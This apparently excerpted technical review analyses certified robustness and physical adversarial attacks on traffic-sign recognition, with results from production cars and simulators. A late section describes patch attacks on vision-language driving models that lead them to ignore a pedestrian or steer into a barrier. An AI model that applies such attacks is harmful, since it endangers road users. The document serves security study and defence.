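A network is too complicated for anyone to calculate pA exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to find a value that pA almost certainly exceeds, accepting a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all n copies receive the same answer, the sample only supports the claim that pA is at least 0.001^(1/n). This puts a ceiling on the radius:

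r ≤ σ × Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n))

The 5% sticker in the earlier stop-sign example has an L2 norm of about 43 at 224 by 224 pixels. The table shows how much noise a certificate would need to cover a perturbation that large.

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | σ needed for a radius of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ | 29 |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ | 14 |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ | 10 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise with a σ of 11 would typically move each value by about nine times the difference between black and white, and no classifier could classify a sign under that noise reliably enough for a certificate. Using ten times as many noisy copies would hardly help, since it raises the maximum certified radius only from 3.8σ to 4.3σ.

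A better network would not solve the problem either. Suppose a classifier only has to tell apart two exact images, a 30 sign and the same sign altered to read 80, that are a distance D apart. The best possible classifier correctly identifies a fraction Φ(D/2σ) of noisy copies. Substituting this into the formula gives a radius of D/2 for any σ. In the earlier example D was about 43, so the radius could not exceed about 22, half of what the sticker requires.

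Cohen and colleagues anticipate a related complaint, that a fixed L2 radius means less in a larger image. They reply that larger images also tolerate more noise. Shrinking an image from 224 pixels across to 32 averages 49 values into one, which cuts the noise to a seventh. A classifier can then tolerate seven times the σ at the higher resolution, and its radius can grow sevenfold. The reply is correct, but the sticker's norm also grows sevenfold, so the certificate gets no closer to covering it.

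A sticker that puts the image outside the ball will not necessarily fool the classifier. The smoothed classifier that Wu and colleagues tested still classified most stop signs with stickers correctly, but no proof guarantees that result.

Certification was also slow, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on the graphics processor that Cohen and colleagues used. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.5 km in that time. Plain classification with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 1.5σ. Faster processors, or many in parallel, would shorten the wait. Still, a carmaker would naturally certify a set of test images in advance, and those radii do not apply to the new images a car's camera records on the road.

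### From one norm to another

The radius of 1.16 sounds generous next to a budget of 8/255, until both are in the same norm. A perturbation that changes all d values of an image by the same amount a has an L2 norm of a × √d. An L2 certificate of radius r therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of only r/√d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is:

1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0030

This L∞ radius is about three quarters of one grey level out of 255. An 8-bit file cannot record a change smaller than one level, so the guarantee covers no altered 8-bit file.

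The L2 ball contains some altered files, but it leaves out very slight changes. If the light fades enough to lower every value by one level, the change has an L2 norm of 1.52, and turning one pixel from black to white gives 1.73. Both exceed the ball's radius of 1.16. To guarantee the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 at this resolution, an L2 certificate would need a radius of 12.2, which requires a σ of at least 3.2 with 100,000 copies.

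*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) extends smoothing to models that output numbers, such as a camera's position. It gives the general rule for converting an L2 radius to a p-norm with p ≥ 2, which is to divide the radius by d^(1/2 − 1/p). For the L∞ norm, this divisor is √d.

Converting in the other direction, from L∞ to L2, loses just as much. An L∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 8/255, because a slightly larger L2 perturbation could be concentrated in one pixel value and exceed the L∞ limit. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, warn that an attacker can get around a certificate by working in a different norm. Someone putting a sticker on a sign isn't constrained by any norm, so a larger certified radius in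 one norm may not make the classifier any more robust on the road.

### Interval bounds and nine traffic signs

Other methods analyse the network itself and need no random noise. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of defences, describes the simplest, interval bound propagation. This method starts with a range for every pixel value, such as the original plus or minus 8/255. From these ranges it calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer could take, then repeats this layer by layer up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "stop" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network will classify every image within the ranges as "stop".

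The ranges are safe but often too wide. Suppose pixel value a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. One unit computes a + b, with a range of 0.5 to 0.9, and another passes on a. If a unit in the next layer subtracts the second from the first, the result is always b, between 0.1 and 0.3. But the method treats the two inputs as independent, even though both depend on a, so it calculates a range of −0.1 to 0.5. Such errors grow with every layer, and the method may fail to certify a robust network. More precise tools account for some of these dependencies and split hard problems into smaller cases, but they take longer to run.

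VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verification tools, includes a traffic-sign test. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) introduced the test and reported that no tool from the 2022 competition could handle it. The test uses three classifiers for German road signs, whose weights are mostly +1 or −1 so that they take little computation to run. They classify about 96%, 95% and 82% of ordinary test images correctly. Each classifier is tested on three randomly chosen images with L∞ budgets of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. These are presumably grey levels, since a budget of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale would allow any image. For each image and budget, a tool has to prove that the label never changes within the budget or find an altered image on which it does.

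Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that no tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found an error in 36 cases and left nine undecided. The runner-up found errors in 22. Each of the nine images accounts for five cases, so the errors α,β-CROWN found must involve at least eight images.

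The tools once could not read the problem and can now settle 80% of it, and every answer so far has been an error by the classifier. Nine images and an unusual kind of network are too little evidence to judge sign classifiers in general, and an attacker beside the road might be unable to reproduce the errors.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Recent results come from standard photograph collections. Ladner and colleagues list L∞ figures for networks that their trainer describes as state of the art. For L2, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) presents a smoothing method called HyCAS, and *LipNeXt* (2026) gives figures for earlier Lipschitz networks, including BRONet (2025). Tiny-ImageNet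 contains 64×64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

| Images | Norm and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | L∞, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | L2, 0.42 | BRONet (2025) | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.75 | HyCAS | up to 85.4% | 44.3% |
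| ImageNet | L2, 1.5 | HyCAS | up to 72.3% | 32.7% |

Some of these results are not the best of their kind. *LipNeXt* reports higher accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks on nearly every measure. HyCAS beat every method in its own comparison, but *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that the leading methods on ImageNet use diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise) to clean up the noisy copies. These pipelines take 9 to 12 times as long as that paper's own method.

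Progress has been slow on large photographs. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of ImageNet test images at an L2 radius of 2, and HyCAS certifies 24.8%. The L∞ figures slightly understate robustness because the checking software timed out on some images. In the first row of the table, it timed out on 6.6% of images after 1,000 seconds each, so the true figure could be as high as 72.6%.

Even a perfect score at these radii would offer little assurance against the sticker, because its norm is almost 30 times the largest radius in the table. Obtaining a certificate can also greatly reduce ordinary accuracy. The network with a certificate for 8/255 mislabels 43% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs, though the task has only ten classes.

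### Certified and wrong

Cullen and colleagues raise an objection to certificates that would apply even if the radii were large. Researchers usually describe a certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That is true in a laboratory, where they know the correct label of each test image. In deployment the correct label is unknown, so the radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image that the model classifies differently, and the model's current answer may already be wrong.

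If a smoothed classifier with a σ of 0.5 labels a stickered stop sign "speed limit 45" in 99% of noisy copies, the certified radius is 1.16, the same as for a clean sign labeled correctly at that rate. The proof is valid, and it guarantees that no further perturbation smaller than this radius will change the label to "stop". Cullen and colleagues give a simpler case, a classifier that assigns every image the same label with probability 0.75. With two labels and a σ of 0.5, every image would receive a certified radius of about 0.34.

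A certificate therefore does not show whether someone has tampered with the input. Attacked images might tend to have smaller radii, because many lie near a boundary between two labels, but Cullen and colleagues call this a rule of thumb with no theory behind it. They consider the lack of a certificate the only reliable signal that current methods give an operator. They also point out that an attacker who can see the radius learns which nearby images are not worth trying, and recommend restricting access to it.

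Their larger worry is that a company that believes its model has a guarantee against adversarial examples may see no need for other protection, even though the guarantee doesn't cover rotations, shifts and many other changes. The researchers warn of "security theater" and compare certificates to privacy guarantees that firms have used as advertising.

They discuss two replies. The first is that any certified improvement makes a model more secure, even if the protection is incomplete. They accept this but think the false confidence is likely to do more harm. The second is that certification is still basic research for technical readers, who are not responsible for what the public expects. They answer that specialists also need to know the limits of a guarantee, and that people without the background will encounter these claims as the methods spread.

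The mathematical part of the argument is beyond dispute. The prediction about complacency is plausible, but it rests on general reasoning about how people react to guarantees, and Cullen and colleagues do not name a company that dropped a safeguard because it had a certificate. The prediction would also be much less convincing if every certificate listed the changes it covers. For a sign classifier the list would be short, and a buyer could see at once that it left out stickers.

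Cullen and colleagues give norm balls too much credit when they call the size of a certified ball a reliable proxy for how easily people could detect an attack. They cite Gilmer and colleagues in support, but the cited paper, *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, disputes that claim with its example of an image shifted by one pixel. Cullen and colleagues also say later that norm distance may not reflect how hard a geometric change is to detect. Their case would be stronger without the citation, because a radius that measures neither correctness nor visibility is even less useful to an operator.

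### Proofs about patches

Xiang and colleagues survey 17 defences whose certificates, like those of Saxena and colleagues, cover any change an attacker makes to one small region of an image.

Many of these defences classify small pieces of the image separately and count each result as a vote. If a patch can touch at most 12 pieces, it can move at most 12 votes from the correct label to another, so a lead of more than 24 votes is safe. Small pieces contain little information, so these defences get about 50% to 70% of clean ImageNet photographs right, while good undefended networks exceed 80%.

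PatchCleanser, from 2021, avoids most of that loss by masking the image at a series of positions, one at a time. The mask is large enough, and its positions close enough together, that at least one placement hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If the classifier gives the same answer for every masked image, PatchCleanser returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each masked image that produced a minority answer and adds a second mask at each position in turn. If a minority answer stays the same under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns it. If none does, it returns the majority answer.

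PatchCleanser certifies an image by checking that the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every possible pair of masks, which means 630 pairs for 36 mask positions. This is enough whatever colours the attacker chooses, because once a mask covers the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask. If the first mask hides the patch, the label is correct and stays correct under any second mask. If the first mask doesn't hide the patch and the classifier gives a wrong label, one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct label, so PatchCleanser rejects the wrong one.

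According to Xiang and colleagues, PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by about 1% and has high certified robustness. They also say that patch defences in general scale to large networks far better than norm certificates did at the time, but that the best ones need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model, which is a serious obstacle in a car.

The remaining assumptions are about the size and number of stickers. Most of these certificates allow for one patch covering about 2% of the image, which is a square about 11 cm on each side if a 75 cm sign fills the picture. The stop sign that Eykholt and colleagues altered had several separate rectangles, and one of the later stickers covered 19% of a real speed limit sign. A defender can choose larger masks, but two large masks may hide the digits on a speed limit sign, which makes a certificate impossible. Saxena and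 colleagues found this problem with a single mask.

A carmaker could still check these assumptions against real signs, which it cannot do with an L2 radius. It can measure the stickers on those signs, find out how large a sticker can be before road crews remove it, and compare that size with the size the certificate covers.

### Proofs about a turning car

Rotation is harder to certify than a patch, because it changes pixels all over the object and the changes depend on what the object looks like. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) certifies systems that combine a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, against rotation. The attacker can turn the car ahead to any angle up to 30 degrees either way, or place it at any distance between 10 and 15 metres. The system must report the car with at least 80% confidence. In a separate test, it must draw a three-dimensional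 box whose overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined volume.

The proof uses L2 balls as a tool, not as a description of the attacker. Huang and colleagues divide the 60-degree range into 600 steps of 0.1 degrees and simulate the scene at each step. Turning the car by a tenth of a degree changes the sensor data only slightly, so smoothing can cover the gap between steps. A chain of small balls therefore covers the full turn, which changes the data far too much for any single ball. Each step takes 1,000 noisy samples, so one scene requires 600,000 runs of the detector.

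The table gives the share of 62 simulated scenes that they certified, for four of their detectors.

| Detector | Sensors | Detection, any angle to 30° | Accurate box, any angle to 30° | Detection, 10 to 15 m | Accurate box, 10 to 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

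The paper's introduction reports certified detection in all scenes and accurate boxes in 53.23% of them, but those results come from different detectors. FocalsConv is certified to detect the turned car in every scene but has no guarantee about where the car is. The 53.23% figure is for CLOCs, the only one of the four detectors with a certificate for box accuracy. Smoothing made CLOCs much more reliable at finding the car. Without it, CLOCs was confident at every tested angle up to 30 degrees in only 3.2% of scenes.

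These proofs assume that no angle between two steps changes the sensor data by more than the steps themselves do, which Huang and colleagues checked by experiment but did not prove. They also assume that the simulator's picture of a turned car matches what real sensors would record. The certificates hold with 95% confidence, and all the scenes come from 15 places in one simulated town. The object in these scenes is a car, but the method could in principle cover a bent or twisted road sign if someone could simulate the sign accurately at every angle.

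Certificates for physical movement can cover ranges as tiny as those for pixel norms. One VNN-COMP test checks whether a classifier of indoor objects keeps its answer when the camera moves, and Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools proved that it does in 93 of 100 cases. These movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A car at 50 km/h travels a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a millionth of a second.

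### A cropped sign and a whole scene

Most of these certificates are for classifiers, which receive a picture with the sign already in the middle. In a car, a detector has to find the sign first. If the detector misses it, the classifier receives nothing, so its certificate is of no use.

Combining the two is not simply a matter of certifying each part. Suppose an attacker's change moves the detector's box by one pixel. The classifier then receives a slightly shifted picture. If the edges in the picture run through 700 pixels and every value there changes by 0.5, the L2 norm of the shift is:

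0.5 × √(3 × 700) ≈ 23

That is about 20 times the radius of 1.16, so a tiny change in the full frame can move the classifier's input far outside its certified ball. Certifying the full frame instead would work no better. A 1920 by 1080 colour frame has about 6.2 million values, so an L2 radius of 1.16 guarantees an L∞ radius of only about an eighth of one grey level.

Researchers have certified detectors only in simplified forms. A VNN-COMP test uses a cut-down version of the detector YOLOv2 on 52-by-52-pixel images, and the best tool proved 66 of 72 cases. In each case, the tool had to show that at least one of the detector's boxes still reports the right object. ObjectSeeker, one of the defences that Xiang and colleagues survey, certifies detectors against patches that hide an object. It loses only about 1% in clean performance and does not need to know the patch's size or shape in advance.

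Xiang and colleagues ask whether a whole driving system would be easier or harder to certify than its parts. It might be easier if one sensor can make up for another, such as when lidar still detects an object that the camera misses. This is more promising for cars and pedestrians than for signs, since a sign's shape is little help in reading the number painted on it.

The guarantees for YOLOv2 and ObjectSeeker also cover only objects that are really there. In the YOLOv2 test, a case counts as proved even if the detector reports extra objects, and ObjectSeeker deals only with hiding attacks. Neither guarantee rules out a poster that makes a car report a stop sign on an empty stretch of road.

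## Production cars tested with adversarial signs

A car records many images of a sign as it approaches, and its software combines them before it shows a warning or brakes. Most success rates and certificates in research on adversarial examples describe a single image. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on complete systems by driving four production car models past altered signs, and nearly all the attacks failed.

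### Two successes in thirty combinations

The researchers tested five functions, each consisting of one car model recognising one kind of sign. On each function they tried three published hiding attacks, which make a real sign go undetected. They designed each attack separately on two surrogate models, stand-ins that an attacker can study in the hope that what fools them also fools the car. This gave 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations, and they ran each three times at 5 mph.

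The attacks succeeded in 2 of 30 combinations, or 6.67%, and had no effect in the other 28. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. Both successes were against one car's stop sign recognition, where the attack worked on every run.

An average over four cars poorly predicts the result for any one of them. On the vulnerable function, two of six combinations worked, while none of 24 worked on the other four functions. Other cars of the vulnerable model presumably run the same software, so a sign that works on one should work on the rest. However, the two successful combinations worked in every run of only three, and an attack with a true success rate of 37% would succeed in all three runs about one time in 20.

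The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% has at least two possible causes. The original papers reported attacks on research models, and an attack often transfers poorly to a model it was not developed on. They also counted the images that fooled a model, while the car tests counted whole drives past a sign.

### Sign memory

The researchers attribute much of the drop to a design they found in most of the cars, in which the system remembers a detected sign until the car has passed it. This is useful because a lorry can block the camera's view, and a roadside sign leaves the picture before the car reaches the stop line.

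A single detection is therefore enough to defeat a hiding attack, which has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. The researchers' two metrics score an attack over the whole approach:

SysHA (hiding) = probability that the car misses the sign at every moment

SysAA (appearing) = probability that the car reports the false sign at one moment or more

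The metrics are easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose an attack has the same chance p of succeeding at each of n moments, and the moments are independent of one another. Then:

hiding success = pⁿ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each of 20 moments succeeds over the whole approach with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The appearing attack is therefore about seven times as likely to work over the whole approach, even though the hiding attack looks nine times as dangerous when judged image by image.

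The logic is sound for any car with such a memory, but it does not fully explain the test results. Three of the four cars had one. If memory were the main protection, the car without it should have been the easiest to fool, but it resisted every attack, and the one car that the attacks fooled has a memory. Poor transfer from the surrogate models probably explains some of the failed attacks, and four cars are too few to separate the two causes.

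### Moments that succeed or fail together

Successive images of a sign show the same sticker in the same light from almost the same place, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If an attack always succeeded or failed at all 20 moments together, its success rate per approach would equal its rate at each moment, whether that was 90% for a hiding attack or 10% for an appearing attack. Real attacks fall somewhere between this and full independence. At the 51.6% average from the original papers, a hiding attack would have about two chances in a million of working at all 20 moments if they were independent, far below the one in fifteen that the researchers observed.

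Success also changes with distance, because a pattern that is too small to affect detection at 30 metres may hide the sign completely at 6 metres. A car may also need more than one detection before it accepts a sign. The table shows what happens to the same two attacks if the car needs three detections.

| Attack, with success per moment | Independent moments, one detection needed | Independent moments, three detections needed | Moments that succeed or fail together |
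|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, 90% | 12% | 68% | 90% |
| Appearing, 10% | 88% | 32% | 10% |

Making a car slower to accept false signs also makes real signs easier to hide. The success of either attack depends as much on the car's rule for accepting a sign, which has nothing to do with pixels, as on the adversarial pattern.

Speed also matters, because a faster car has less time to detect the sign. Halving the number of independent chances to detect it raises the hiding attack's chance of success from 12% to 35%. At 5 mph, the test cars had about six times as many frames of each sign as they would have had at 30 mph. Many of those extra frames were nearly identical, but the low speed probably still made the signs easier to detect.

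### An earlier test with speed limit signs

An earlier test on one car had looked much worse for the manufacturer. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed limit signs so that the car would read a different number. They placed the signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove past at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap.

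The researchers chose these signs from about 1,500 designs, which they showed on a television screen and photographed from various distances and angles. A design passed if a classifier that they had not used to make it misread it in more than 90% of the views where that classifier read the clean sign correctly. About 100 designs passed, and the researchers picked a smaller set by hand to print. The 40% is therefore the success rate for heavily selected signs. An attacker can select signs the same way, so 40% is a fair estimate for someone patient, but it does not contradict the low rate for published attacks that nobody had screened this way.

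The two tests also defined success differently. Morgulis and colleagues counted the attack as a failure when the car showed no sign, because they considered ignoring a suspicious sign a valid defence, but a hiding attack succeeds when this happens. They did count it as a success when an altered sign froze the recognition system for about a minute, which they had not expected and could not explain. Sign memory could help or hinder an attack that changes the number, depending on whether the car keeps its first reading or its latest.

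When choosing the signs, Morgulis and colleagues judged the visibility of the patterns by eye because they found that the L1 and L2 norms did not reflect it well enough. They also restricted the changes to shades of grey, because an unusual colour stands out on a black and white sign while grey blotches can pass for wear or sun damage.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A false or missing sign on the dashboard matters most if it changes how the car drives. Researchers measure this with closed-loop tests, in which the software's decisions immediately affect what happens next (*AD²*, 2026). Open-loop tests run the software on recorded data instead. Most closed-loop tests use simulators. *Dynamic Deception* used a simulator because a physical attack would be costly and could endanger pedestrians.

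In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested five pairings of a published stop-sign attack with a detector. They filmed printed signs from 45 metres down to 4, measured how often each detector found them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car that tracks objects, plans and brakes. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten drives per speed, no attack made the car cross the stop line, although the most effective one had a success rate of 71.2% when scored image by image.

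The detection rates behind that 71.2% explain how both results can be true.

| Distance | Clean sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The average covers nine distance ranges, and in five of them the detector could not find the clean sign either. Averaged the same way, the detector missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time, so the stickers added only about five percentage points to the miss rate. Between 10 and 20 metres, where a car at these speeds must begin to brake, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

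The simulation removed detections at random at the measured rates, which treats the moments as independent and so favours the car. Wang and colleagues also improved the attack by designing stickers for the sizes at which a sign appears during an approach, with most weight on the distances that matter for braking. The rate of stop-line violations rose by around 70 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues used this improved attack in their paper on the AdROD defence. In their road test, the printed patch had no effect beyond 12 metres, hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and hid it completely only between 8 and 4 metres. A car that stored signs after one detection would have registered this one before the patch began to work.

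The researchers then simulated a car that starts to stop after detecting the sign three times within a short period, including twice in consecutive frames. With a clean sign, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the same patch on the sign at each speed, the undefended car missed more stops as it went faster. Over 20 metres, its software processes 72 frames of the sign at 20 km/h but only 36 at 40 km/h. When they matched the patch's brightness to its surroundings, which weakens the attack, the car still missed more than 10% of stops at 40 km/h.

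For appearing attacks, the evidence from production cars better fits the memory account, in which a car remembers a sign after detecting it once. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, the DiffSign posters nearly always fooled two production vehicles. The researchers drove each vehicle away between runs to clear its memory, so that one success could not carry over to the next run. They also argue that, because of memory, an attack that succeeds in 47.8% of frames at night would succeed on 100% of drives.

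Those runs counted a success as soon as the false sign appeared on the car's display, whether or not the car slowed down. In a simulator, DiffSign stopped a car in all ten drives, while three rival attacks never did. The researchers attribute the difference to range, because software that recognises a false sign only when the car is close has too little time to act on it. An appearing attack may need the software to recognise the sign only once to put it on the display, but to stop the car, the software must recognise it early and probably several times.

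Closed-loop tests of real cars may become more common. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that connects a simulator to physical vehicles, including commercial models from Tesla, Xiaomi and XPENG, and records when human drivers take over. The paper does not report how often attacks on those cars succeed.

### Billboards and vision-language models

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in camera images and describes in words what they show and what the car should do. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked three of these models in a simulator. In one scene, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model overlook a pedestrian on a crossing, and in the other, a patch on a billboard was meant to make it recommend turning right,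 into a concrete barrier. The attacker could only send images to the models and read their answers.

With the patch, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without it. The longest run of consecutive unsafe answers averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, with frames taken half a second apart. If each of ten frames had an independent 75% chance of an unsafe answer, the longest run would average about five, so the errors cluster even at this spacing. The run lengths are less certain, because at the stated speeds and distances the car would pass the patch in about seven or eight frames, but the paper reports 8 to 12.

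Fernandez and colleagues conclude that requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop these attacks. LeapVAD had the longest runs, which they attribute to the memory bank it uses to make decisions. If they are right, memory can prolong a mistake as well as preserve a correct detection. They measured what the models recommended but did not report how often a car hit the pedestrian or the barrier.

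*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), by four of the same researchers, found that a patch designed for one of the three models kept 73% to 91% of its effect on the others. By contrast, attacks designed on surrogates mostly failed on the production cars. Transfer was strongest between models with similar image encoders, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model, so an attacker who knows that a car uses a public encoder may have a much better chance than one who has to guess. Nobody has yet shown the same transfer from these research models to a car on sale.

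### Time, memory and response

A pixel budget ε is defined for one image, so it does not include how many images the car will record, how long the car keeps a sign in memory or how far from the sign it must begin to brake. In the production-car tests and the simulations, these factors determined whether the same altered sign was harmless.

Applying ε to every frame of a video would still not give an adequate threat model, because the attacker could choose a new perturbation for each frame, which is impossible with a printed sticker. The limit would also not account for the car's memory or brakes.

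Certificates have the same limitation. Suppose a detector had a proof for only one frame in 20, and an attack stayed within what the proof covered. If the car stored that one correct detection, the proof would be enough to defeat a hiding attack. Ruling out an appearing attack would require a proof for all 20 frames. A certified accuracy of 5% could therefore be ample against hiding attacks but nearly useless against appearing attacks, so a carmaker cannot judge a detector's protection from the percentage alone.

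The correction applies equally to researchers who reject pixel norms and measure physical attacks instead. A hiding attack that succeeds on 70% of images may never cause a missed stop if the car can detect the sign in the other 30% and remember it. Papers that report only per-image success rates for hiding attacks have probably overstated the danger, at least for cars with sign memory. Papers on appearing attacks may have understated it for the same reason.

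For some attacks, a threat model has to describe the attacker's strategy over a whole journey rather than a single image. *Beyond Crash* (2026) presents JackZebra, in which an attacker drives in front of the victim's car and displays a pattern that steers it. The attacker chooses each new pattern based on how the car responded to the last one. In simulation, the attack led the car to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes.

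Researchers can run norm-bounded attacks in a closed loop, but only by giving the attacker much more access. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, used PGD within an L∞ budget on small research cars travelling at 1 to 2 metres per second. They assumed the attacker had already broken into the car's software and could change each frame just before the model received it. PGD disturbed the steering, but its calculations also slowed the car's processing and lowered the frame rate. When an attacker with the same access instead overwrote the model's steering commands, the car pulled consistently to one side, and the attack took almost no extra computation.

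## A perception requirement written in pixel norms

A carmaker that buys its sign classifier from a supplier has to write down how well the classifier must resist attack. An engineer who took the numbers from the research literature might write this invented requirement:

> The sign classifier shall keep 90% accuracy under L∞ perturbations of 8/255.

The sentence looks precise, but two suppliers could test the same classifier against it and get opposite results.

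### What the sentence leaves open

The phrase "the sign classifier" leaves out the detector that has to find the sign first, so an attack on the detector cannot affect the score. A poster that the car mistakes for a sign cannot affect the score either, because the test images all show real signs.

"Keep 90% accuracy" could mean 90% of all test images or 90% of the accuracy on clean images. For a classifier that reads 96% of clean signs correctly, the second meaning requires only 86.4% accuracy. Average accuracy also doesn't show which signs fail. If stop signs make up 4% of the test images, a classifier could misread every one of them under attack and still score 96%. An attacker can choose which signs to target. If one sign in ten is vulnerable, a route with ten signs has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one vulnerable sign.

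The phrase "under L∞ perturbations" does not specify who searches for the perturbations, or how thoroughly. A supplier that runs the one-step attack from 2014 will usually report a higher score than one that runs AutoAttack, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the weaker test. The carmaker could demand a proof instead, but no tool in the 2026 verification competition produced one for a traffic sign.

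A budget of 8/255 applies to different images depending on where the tester makes the change. Suppose a sign covers 28 by 28 pixels in the camera's frame and the software enlarges it to 224 by 224. A tester who alters the enlarged image can change 64 pixels for every one the camera recorded, which makes the test much harsher than one on the original frame.

The attacker in this requirement knows the whole model and can write to the image data inside the car, but changes each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. The same access might allow the attacker to target the steering commands instead.

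### What a pass or a failure would show

A pass would mean that the attacks tried had failed on at least 90% of the test images, but it would be little evidence that the classifier could resist stickers. One sign classifier that Wu and colleagues trained came within a few points of passing, yet it misread more than half of the stop signs with stickers.

If a classifier failed this test, that would show that small changes to the test images can change its answer. That may matter, since an attacker can tune a small printed pattern to survive being photographed. But a classifier that fails this test may still pass a physical one. The face classifier trained on rectangles failed completely at 8/255 and still recognised nearly every face with a patch covering a tenth of the image.

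A bigger worry is how a supplier would respond to failing the test. The most direct way to pass is probably L∞ adversarial training, which tends to lower accuracy on clean images. The unaltered image is inside the ball, so a passing classifier must read at least 90% of clean signs correctly, but the requirement allows it to misread the other 10% on every drive, with no attacker present.

The requirement does have practical advantages. Running 100 steps of PGD on 10,000 images takes a million gradient calculations, or about 17 minutes at 1,000 per second. Engineers can repeat the test on the same files next year, which isn't possible on a test track because the sunlight changes. The carmaker can also compare suppliers fairly if it fixes the images, their size and the attack. PGD needs access to the model's gradients, though, so a supplier that will not share its model has to run the test itself.

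### What standards and regulations ask for

In countries that apply *UN Regulation No. 155* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2025), a new type of car needs cybersecurity approval from an approval authority before it can be sold. According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the regulation maps closely to ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), a standard for managing cybersecurity risk during a vehicle's development and use. The specification ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers the safety of AI in cars.

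Other documents cover AI in general. ISO/IEC (2023) published standard 24029-2 on proving that neural networks are robust, and the survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists it among the standards relevant to such vehicles. ISO/IEC (2025) then drafted a companion, 24029-3, on statistical tests. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers robustness and cybersecurity. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compiled a taxonomy of attacks and defences for the US standards agency NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2).

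Three of these texts are only partly public, and for those the table describes the public part.

| Document | Free to read | Perturbation measure | Physical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Scope | None | None |
| UNECE Regulation No. 155 | All | None | Yes, one who interferes with sensors; no mention of road signs |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Contents and introduction | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Opening clauses | No norm; examples include a 5-degree rotation | None |
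| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | All | A "fixed maximum" perturbation, with no norm or size | None |
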